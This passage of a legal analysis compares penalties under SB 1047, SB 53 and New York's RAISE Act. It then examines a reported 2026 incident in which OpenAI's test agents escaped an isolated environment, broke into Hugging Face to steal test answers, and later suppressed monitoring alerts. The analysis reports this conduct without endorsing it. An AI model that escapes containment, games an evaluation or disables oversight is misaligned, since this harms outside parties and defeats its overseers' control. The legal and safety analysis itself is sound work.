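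Under SB 53, the attorney general only has to show that the framework promised the test and the company did not run it. The case is much easier to win, but the penalty is at most $1 million, or 0.05 percent of revenue. The developer's best argument might be that the promise falls outside the framework, which SB 53 defines as protocols for catastrophic risks. That might be true of a promise to test only whether the model could help human hackers, but the promise in this example also covers attacks that the model carries out itself, so the argument would probably fail.

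New York's attorney general could claim another $1 million under the amended RAISE Act, on the same proof. Morrison Foerster points out that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, while New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. A company selling nationwide should therefore expect to face both laws from January 2027. The two penalties together would cost this developer at most $2 million, or 0.1 percent of its revenue.

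The June text also required developers to implement their protocols, with a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation, or 0.5 percent of revenue. New York's maximums matched SB 1047's for a model that cost the minimum $100 million to train, but they did not grow with the cost of training. New York's maximum is a fifth of SB 1047's for this developer and would be a fiftieth for a $5 billion training run.

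### The weak plan

SB 1047 would have treated a developer that followed a weak plan much like one that broke a good plan. The maximum penalty would again have been $50 million, but here the state would have had to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that better precautions would have prevented the damage. An hour of testing would look careless if leading rivals spent weeks on the same kind of test, but the state would have a harder case if they all spent an hour. The state could also have accused the developer of releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

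Under SB 53 the developer owes nothing if its framework covers the ten required topics and its public statements are accurate. In this case, a court could judge only whether the framework was complete and whether the developer had followed it, although Brookings presents the law as creating a duty of care by which courts can judge a company. The developer would also owe nothing under the amended RAISE Act, because it can describe even an hour of testing in detail.

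The June text would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million, but New York's attorney general would have had to prove that the safeguards were not appropriate, or that releasing the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The port attack was not a critical harm as New York defined it, which would have complicated the case. She could have argued that a model able to guide a gang through the attack could probably carry out a larger one by itself, a plausible claim that would have required expert evidence. But she would not have had to prove that the weak plan caused any damage, and she could have sued before the attack happened.

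The developer with the weak plan could owe $10 million under the June text and nothing under SB 53, even though the June text's definitions are narrower. They set extra conditions for harm caused by other people, which is why the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the June text's liability standard narrower than SB 53's.

### The lie

The test result would make SB 1047's standard of reasonable care much easier to apply, since the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway. The maximum penalty would still be $50 million. The lie in the newspaper interview would add little to the penalty, because the release caused the damage to the port. The developer's knowledge would matter more for punitive damages, because a jury could find that the chief executive had consciously disregarded other people's safety. The state would need clear and convincing proof of this.

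Under SB 53, the false statement is a violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The state has to prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, but not that the chief executive knew it was. The good-faith defense fails because he had read the result. Releasing the model is a separate violation only if the developer promised in its framework to hold back a model that performed this way. The amended RAISE Act has the same rules and the same maximum penalty for a first violation.

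The June text required proof that the developer had lied knowingly, which is easy to show here. The lie also had to be in or about a document that the law required, which an interview is not. But the text also required developers to keep records of their test results, so a false account of a result was arguably a statement about those records. The maximum penalty for the lie was $10 million. The state could also seek a penalty for the release if it proved an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

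### How many violations, and whose losses?

These maximums assume a single violation. Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53's penalty section sets its limit "per violation", but none of the texts explains how to count violations. Suppose a court finds two violations in the version with the lie. Under SB 53, these might be the interview and a transparency report that repeats the false result, for a total of $2 million. The amended RAISE Act would allow $1 million for the first and $3 million for the second, a total of $4 million, if "subsequent" includes a later violation in the same case. On the same assumption, the June text would allow $40 million for the lie and the release. SB 1047 would allow $50 million plus $150 million, or 10 percent of revenue, for inadequate safeguards and a forbidden release.

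It would take 50 violations of SB 53, or 18 of the amended RAISE Act, to reach SB 1047's maximum penalty for one violation. A state might try to reach that total by counting each day the model was on sale as a separate violation. In New York, the amended Act's wording weighs against this. The New York State Senate (2026) set the penalty for failing to register at $1,000 "for each day", so lawmakers knew how to write a daily penalty and did not write one for the other violations. If a developer repeated the same lie in ten interviews, that might still count as ten violations.

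Damages make a much larger difference, and only SB 1047 let the state claim them. If the attorney general could recover the whole $600 million loss, damages and the $50 million penalty would total $650 million, or 32.5 percent of the developer's revenue. If a jury then added punitive damages equal to the loss, the total would be $1.25 billion, or 62.5 percent. The bill had no formula for punitive damages, so the last figure is only illustrative.

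It is doubtful that the state could have claimed so much. SB 1047 let the attorney general recover "monetary damages" without specifying whose. If that meant only the state's own losses, such as $20 million spent on the emergency response, the total without punitive damages would be $70 million, or 3.5 percent of revenue. The bill directed penalties into a state law enforcement fund but had no procedure for passing damages on to the port or the cargo owners. This slightly favors the narrower reading, since a legislature that wanted the state to collect for the victims would probably have explained how to pay them.

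### What the port could claim for itself

The port could not sue for a breach of any of the four texts, but all of them leave ordinary negligence law in place. If the port and the cargo owners recovered all their losses, the developer would pay $600 million, which is 30 percent of its revenue and 600 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

They would first have to establish that the developer owed them a duty of care, which is still disputed when a user commits the crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers may owe such a duty to the general public. It expects developers to respond that a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation. It would accept that defense only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could have weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. The gang in this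 example simply asked the model, so the defense would be weak.

In the version with the skipped test, the port would want to show the jury the published plan, and California law favors letting it do so. In 1962 a Los Angeles police officer answering a call about a bank robbery hit Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection, and Dillenbeck died. The trial judge did not let his family use police training bulletins, one of which advised officers to slow to about 15 miles per hour when crossing a blind intersection against a signal. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong. The court said that an employer's safety rules are evidence of what due care requires, because they reflect an informed judgment about which precautions are practical, and that an employee's failure to follow them is evidence of negligence.

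A promise to test a model before release fits this reasoning well, because the developer has decided that the test is worth the delay. Cautious wording might not keep the plan out of evidence. Tobriner accepted rules that left room for discretion, such as one that applied "when practicable", if they were specific enough to show how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency. The developer could still tell the jury that it had promised the test out of excessive caution, or that the test did not suit this model. Two judges dissented because they thought the bulletins were lessons rather than rules, and a developer might argue the same about a framework full of aspirations.

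New York is less favorable to victims. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), an audience member relied on the opera house's policy of escorting people to their seats by flashlight when the lights were low. The state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. According to the New York Appellate Digest, the court applied the same principle in 2016 to a youth hockey association that had not enforced its zero-tolerance policy on abusive spectators.

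A developer sued in New York would therefore argue that its promised test went beyond reasonable care. If the judge agreed, the port could not use the broken promise as evidence of negligence, so an ambitious plan could be less useful to victims than a modest one. The lower court's ruling in the opera case (on FindLaw) left open a possible exception for people who had relied on the opera's rule to their detriment. The port probably never read the developer's plan, but a hospital that chose the model because of its promised tests might qualify.

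**A broken statute as evidence.** The port might also argue that the developer broke SB 53 itself, which orders companies to comply with their frameworks. Under Public.law's *Evidence Code section 669*, California courts presume carelessness if four conditions are met:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation caused death, injury or damage to property;
- the harm was of a kind that the law was designed to prevent;
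- the victim belonged to the class of people the law was meant to protect.

This rule is called negligence per se. The developer can rebut the presumption by proving that it acted as a person of ordinary prudence would have.

The first condition looks easy to meet, but the developer could argue that it broke its own rule, not one the legislature wrote. It might cite a 2025 California appeal decision that breaking the terms of a conditional use permit is not negligence per se, which the law firm Horvitz & Levy reported in *Violation of conditional use permit is not negligence per se* (2025). Like those terms, a framework binds one business. The port would answer that SB 53 expressly requires developers to follow their frameworks.

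The third condition is a bigger obstacle. SB 53 is aimed at disasters above $1 billion and at cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight. The port's loss was smaller, and humans directed the attack. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), the judge, not the jury, decides whether this condition is met. Its notes add that courts do not borrow a statutory standard if this would impose liability without fault, which could happen here because a careful company can break its framework by accident. The port would probably get the framework admitted as ordinary evidence but fail to win the presumption. It would have had a much better chance under SB 1047, which was aimed at this kind of attack.

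Negligence law matters most when the plan is weak, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act impose no penalty in that case. The Judicial Council of California notes that obeying a statute does not prove that a company was careful. The port could compare the one-hour test with rivals' published frameworks, which SB 53 has made easier to find. It could also point to the design of the model's safeguards, which *Operational Agency* treats as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care.

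If the developer has lied, its own test result is the best evidence against it. *Operational Agency* cites cases in which manufacturers' internal risk assessments helped show which hazards they knew about or could have discovered. The port could also seek punitive damages under the same section of the Civil Code that SB 1047 cited. If the punitive damages equaled the loss, the developer would owe $1.2 billion, or 60 percent of its revenue, even if no frontier AI statute applied.

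### The four texts side by side

The last three rows give the maximum penalty, excluding damages, for a single first violation in the port case, in dollars and as a share of the developer's revenue.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | June 2025 RAISE text | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care against critical harm; follow a protocol; release no model with an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Have appropriate safeguards; implement a protocol; release no model with an unreasonable risk | As SB 53, plus registration |
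| Fault standard | Lack of reasonable care for most safety duties; none for breaking the protocol | None for breaking the framework; good-faith, reasonable statements excused | "Appropriate" safeguards and "unreasonable" risk, both undefined; knowledge for false statements | As SB 53 |
| Trigger for the main penalty | A violation that causes harm or an imminent danger | A listed violation, with no harm needed | Any violation, with no harm needed | A listed violation, with no harm needed |
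| Enforcer | California attorney general | California attorney general | New York attorney general | New York attorney general; DIGIT for registration |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages and punitive damages are extra | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Skipped test | $50 million (2.5%), if it caused the damage | $1 million (0.05%) | $10 million (0.5%) | $1 million (0.05%) |
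| Weak plan | $50 million (2.5%), if careless and a cause of the damage | Nothing | $10 million (0.5%), if the state proves inadequate safeguards or an unreasonable risk | Nothing |
| Lie about the test | $50 million (2.5%), for the release | $1 million (0.05%) | $10 million (0.5%) | $1 million (0.05%) |

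## How has SB 53 been applied since it took effect?

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI had promised in its own framework. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked another company, though SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California's attorney general sued over the attack in November. The complaint's caption cites two older and broader laws.

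### A disputed promise about GPT-5.3-Codex

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by launching GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex was a high-risk model and that OpenAI released it without these safeguards.

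OpenAI disputes this. It reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work for long periods without help). It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The state would have to prove different things under the two readings. If a high cybersecurity risk is enough to require the safeguards, the attorney general only has to show that OpenAI gave the model that rating and left the safeguards out. OpenAI's own documents might establish both facts. If autonomy matters too, the state also has to prove that the model could work alone for long periods, and experts would argue at trial over test results. A more cautious company might promise safeguards only for models it "determines" to be autonomous, and the state could then lose even if that determination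 was wrong.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and there is a good case for reading a framework against the developer that wrote it. Judges are reluctant to penalize a company that could not tell what the law required, but this argument for leniency is weaker than usual when the company wrote the requirement itself.

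If a judge preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have to pay up to $1 million for the release, even if its own misreading was honest. The good-faith defense might still protect OpenAI from liability for saying it had complied.

The wording would have mattered less under SB 1047. The state could have accused OpenAI of departing from its protocol, and if that failed, it could have argued that releasing the model without the safeguards was careless regardless of what the protocol required.

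Still, the episode shows some benefit from publication, because an outside group could compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct soon after the launch. Those promises were by then legally binding. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework again, this time over its Astra models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models had left that environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena's 2026 analysis for LawAI, describes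 the attack as the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It also found that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected.

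### Did OpenAI have to report it?

OpenAI had to report the attack only if it was one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the attack was none of those three.

SB 53's provision on unauthorized access to a model's weights requires a report only if the access causes death or bodily injury. The state alleges that in a separate attack OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. Even if that access had extended to the weights, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it under this provision unless someone was killed or injured.

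Access to five customer datasets is also nowhere near the scale of disaster at which a catastrophic risk would have materialized.

"Loss of control" best describes the event in ordinary English, since hundreds of agents did something their developer had not asked for and did not know about. But under SB 53, loss of control too counts only if someone is killed or injured. Under the broader July 2025 draft, OpenAI might have had to report the attack if a court had treated the intrusion as property damage.

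The remaining category, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, needs no injury. Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions in turn:

- **Deception.** The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which may amount to deceiving OpenAI. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
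- **The evaluation.** Deception does not count if the developer was running a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack computers in a controlled setting. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- **Increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest condition, because an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries is a long way from mass death or $1 billion in damage.

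They may be a little too pessimistic about catastrophic risk. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI's agents had just carried out one that lasted more than two days. The damage was small, but the agents were only trying to get a set of test answers. If their task had required disabling a hospital's computers, it is not obvious that OpenAI's monitoring would have stopped them sooner. The case for reporting is weaker on deception, since escaping from a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

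A later discovery fits the definition better. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An agent that suppresses alerts is subverting its developer's monitoring, and probably deceiving the people who rely on them. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public cannot check what it decided, because incident reports are confidential.

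KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reads the law more narrowly. It says that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This account omits the category for deception and makes the exclusion too broad. A developer that tests a model's hacking skills and discovers that the model has also been falsifying its logs cannot rely on the exclusion.

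A mandatory report would have added little for this attack. OpenAI gave a public account within five days of Hugging Face's disclosure, and SB 53 requires a report to contain little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would want to know, including how strong the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how the company detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. The required report would not have answered most of these questions.

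The gap in the law matters more for incidents that no victim notices. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. A partial answer for OpenAI was available by November. According to the state's complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If these figures are right, the company had disclosed at most a third of them to the public.

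Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody has been harmed. They argue that SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires a developer to know too much before it reports, since a report is meant to help establish whether an event was deceptive or dangerous. This is convincing, because a developer could send a short confidential notice with little effort, and the state could ask for more detail about the few incidents that seemed serious. The same criticism applies to the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which use the same definition.

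### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

SB 1047 defined safety incidents more broadly. Its definition included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, as well as a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and did not require deception or injury. The attack seems to fit both descriptions, assuming the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them.

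For SB 1047 to require a report, the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. It probably did, because the chance of serious damage was surely higher while hundreds of agents were loose on the internet than it had been before. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed a risk without increasing it, and that the risk fell once the company had repaired its test environment. The report would have been due within 72 hours, so if OpenAI knew about the attack by 16 July, it would have had to tell the attorney general by 19 July, two days before it told the public.

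It is less clear whether the bill would have made OpenAI liable for the attack. Many of its safety duties would not yet have applied, because OpenAI was still evaluating these models. But the duties that began before training would have, including the duty to take reasonable care to implement appropriate measures against unreasonable risks. The attorney general could have argued that a careful developer would not test hacking agents behind weak barriers with poor monitoring. If a court agreed, and found that the violation had harmed or misappropriated Hugging Face's property, it could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute.

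The state would still have had to connect the poor barriers to the risk of a critical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been evidence of that risk, but it was not itself a critical harm.

After the attack, Scott Wiener and others told Mission Local that vetoing SB 1047 had been a mistake. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode AI, said the bill would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years.

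The estimate seems high for disclosure, since Newsom signed SB 53 only a year after his veto, but too low for audits, which SB 53 doesn't require. It is less certain whether an audit would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An auditor might have discovered this by interviewing those researchers, but one who just compared OpenAI's practice with its written protocol would have found a violation only if the protocol had promised better monitoring.

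### From the subpoena to the lawsuit

Other states reacted first. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts elsewhere wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was secure and isolated. This is close to an accusation of negligence, because it concerns a precaution that OpenAI did not take, regardless of what it knew about the agents' plans.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, while his office continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for information, let the state ask about incidents that fell outside SB 53's reporting rules.

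The state says that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with public nuisances. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs name SB 53.

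Some of the accusations nevertheless resemble violations of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how closely it controlled its experiments. Breaking those policies would violate SB 53 only if they were part of OpenAI's published framework. Misleading the public might also violate the law if the statements concerned catastrophic risk or the framework. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, an issue that SB 53's whistleblower rules address.

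According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company "over a challenge that has been identified by every major AI lab". He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

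NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. But a common failing can still be careless, as the case of the tugboat without a radio showed. The comparison would help OpenAI more if it could show that its barriers and monitoring were at least as good as its competitors'.

### How much fault does the state allege?

Bonta accuses OpenAI of more than one degree of fault. He alleges in the complaint that the company misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, and "deliberately omits or removes" protections when it experiments with models. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is reckless if the danger is great enough,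 but missing one may be only negligent.

The alleged removal of protections may be less serious than it sounds. Researchers who want to measure how well a model can attack computers have to turn off the filters that make it refuse, because refusals would hide what it can do. Similarly, nobody considers it misconduct for a laboratory to knowingly handle a dangerous virus if the containment is good. OpenAI's knowledge that the models were dangerous therefore matters mainly because it raises the standard of containment and monitoring that a careful company would meet.

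There is good evidence that an escape was foreseeable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI employee, told KQED that they had worked at the company on what would happen when models could cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. Arnold and Llerena find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape and carry out such a sophisticated plan. The escape could still have been foreseeable, because the legal test is whether a reasonable company would have recognized the kind of danger, even if nobody at the company expected that particular attack.

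The state will have more difficulty proving that OpenAI knew about the escape while it was happening. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Because OpenAI had promised constant oversight, the delay supports a charge of carelessness, but it also makes it less likely that managers watched the attack and chose to let it continue. The state will have a much stronger case for recklessness if it can show that an engineer reported escaping agents weeks before the attack and a manager continued the tests.

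### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The law does not require harm to a competitor, and the state generally doesn't have to prove that the company intended to do wrong. The degree of fault required depends on whether the state alleges that the practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law, and the state must prove whatever level of fault that law requires, if any. A claim of this kind is the natural way for the state to bring SB 53 into the case. If OpenAI had accidentally broken its framework, the state could argue that it had acted unlawfully, even though the company had been careful. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, which supports this argument, but OpenAI might reply that the legislature chose a specific penalty for breaking a framework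 and did not mean to add another.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove a deliberate or reckless falsehood, as it would for ordinary fraud. If OpenAI announced that its agents could not leave their test environment, and reasonably believed it, SB 53's good-faith exception would protect the statement. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception. It also covers claims unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as an assurance that experiments won't affect other companies' data.

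Unfairness is the vaguest of the three. California courts have used several tests for it, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. Applied to OpenAI, that test would resemble Learned Hand's method for negligence. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is useful, because a developer that doesn't test cannot know which safeguards the model needs. A court would have to ask whether OpenAI could have gained the same benefit with stronger barriers and more people watching, and at what cost. If it could have, the risk to other companies was hard to justify.

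The complaint requests $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, Xinhua reports. SB 53's maximum is 400 times as much, but the Unfair Competition Law can still produce a larger total, depending on how a judge counts violations. With two defendants, each violation could cost $5,000:

- If every loss of control counts once, 80 incidents would cost $400,000.
- If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counts separately, the total would be $3.5 million.
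- If OpenAI misled 100,000 Californians and the judge counts each person, the total would be $500 million.

There is precedent for the last method. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Judges have discretion over both the number of violations and the penalty for each, and the law requires them to consider how willful the misconduct was. Bonta's allegations of knowledge could therefore increase the penalty, even though he may not need them to win.

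The state also seeks restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because the models in the July tests included one that OpenAI had not released. Bonta could argue that lax testing helped the company release its products sooner, but he would have to estimate how much that time was worth.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (NPR and Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit seeks monetary damages. The complaint's title mentions only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, so "monetary damages" is probably a loose description of the penalties and profits the suit seeks. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of cleaning up after the attack.

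### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an interference with a right that a whole community or a large number of people share, such as when a factory fouls a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anything connected to the internet. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from these experiments.

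The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A court decides whether it is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the activity. Nuisance does not always require proof of a particular state of mind, but knowledge has been decisive in some California cases. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), about lead paint in old houses, an appeal court held the manufacturers responsible because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Merely making and selling it would not have been enough. This may be one reason Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew. His case is simpler in one respect, because OpenAI ran the tests itself, whereas the paint companies' customers had applied the paint.

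The public right is the doubtful part of the nuisance claim, because Hugging Face is a single company and unauthorized access to its datasets is a private injury. The state has to show either that the wider series of incidents has already interfered with the public's use of the internet, or that the danger of a future attack counts as interference. The complaint mentions attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and a foreign government's health data, which makes the problem look less like a dispute between two companies. It also warns of attacks on power grids and hospitals, but these have not happened, and a judge may be unwilling to call a company a nuisance for what its future models might do.

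If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, meaning to remove the danger. The court might require stronger isolation, human monitoring or independent checks before the company tests its next hacking model. The cost of complying has no fixed limit. The paint manufacturers eventually settled for $305 million.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
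| What the state must prove | A broken framework, a missing document or report, or a false statement about catastrophic risk | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right |
| Fault | None for breaking the framework; good-faith, reasonable statements excused | Depends on the borrowed law if unlawful; no intent needed if deceptive; a weighing of harm and benefit is one test if unfair | Unreasonableness, and in some cases knowledge of the hazard |
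| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation and defendant, restitution, and possibly profits | The cost of removing the danger |
| Court orders to change conduct | Not mentioned | Available | Available |

The last row suggests why the state might prefer the older laws even if it could prove a breach of SB 53. A $1 million penalty would matter little to OpenAI, but an order to change how it tests models could delay its research. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make the company change its practices as well as pay penalties. Six days after filing the suit, he wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, The News International, 2026).

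To decide under the older laws whether the tests were unfair, or unreasonably dangerous to the public, a judge would also have to consider how good OpenAI's precautions should have been, a question that SB 53 avoids. SB 1047 would have raised the same question through its reasonable care standard, but it included a list of considerations to help answer it, which the judge in San Francisco does not have. OpenAI could fairly complain that the state is seeking by court order a kind of safety duty that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state could answer that Newsom vetoed one particular bill and that companies had to avoid creating public nuisances long before it existed.

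### A private suit under the same law

Unlike SB 53's penalty clause, the Unfair Competition Law allows some private suits. On 12 November, four days before Bonta filed, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites Anthropic's warning in a stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their models but continue to make them more powerful.

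Future plaintiffs can use candid warnings like these as evidence that a developer knew about its models' dangers, which gives developers a reason to describe those dangers in less detail. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but their lawyers may still encourage them to use bland language.

The nonprofits want a court to halt the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their request goes well beyond SB 1047's ban on release, which would have applied to one dangerous model at a time. It also goes beyond Bonta's suit, which concerns how one company conducts its tests. A judge would need much stronger evidence to stop five companies from developing new models than to order OpenAI to repair its test environment.

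The groups may also have trouble showing that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare for the lawsuit. The four groups would therefore have to prove what they spent responding to the companies' conduct before the court considered whether that conduct was unfair.

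## Could these standards be overridden or made stricter?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although members of both parties were working on one. President Trump had attacked state AI laws by executive order, which is a weaker tool than an act of Congress. In California, OpenAI had asked the legislature to extend SB 53, and Attorney General Rob Bonta was sponsoring a bill that would go much further.

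### What a president can do alone

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by saying so in a statute. A court can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, for example because nobody could obey both. An executive order does not preempt state law on its own, because it instructs federal agencies and does not bind the states.

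Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, works indirectly against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes its two main tools. The order told the U.S. attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over in a federal broadband program after they have paid for building networks.

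Losing the broadband money would make SB 53 more expensive for California to keep, but would not invalidate it. The state could also argue that only Congress can attach such a condition to money it granted. A lawsuit could invalidate the law, but the task force would need a legal ground, and the president's opinion that a law is onerous isn't one. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

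Butler is right about the law, but a state may back down before a court rules. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already been revising the act, so the suits may not be the only reason for the change.

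Broadband Breakfast's account of the year, published on 29 November, mentions no other suits over state AI laws, and none over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The leading developers have little reason to challenge either law, because the penalties are small, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a company that got a disclosure law struck down might then face a stricter one.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, took another approach in July 2026, asking for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if it does, the theory fits SB 53 badly, because a company can easily obey both the federal ban on deception and California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic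 risk.

### What Congress might do

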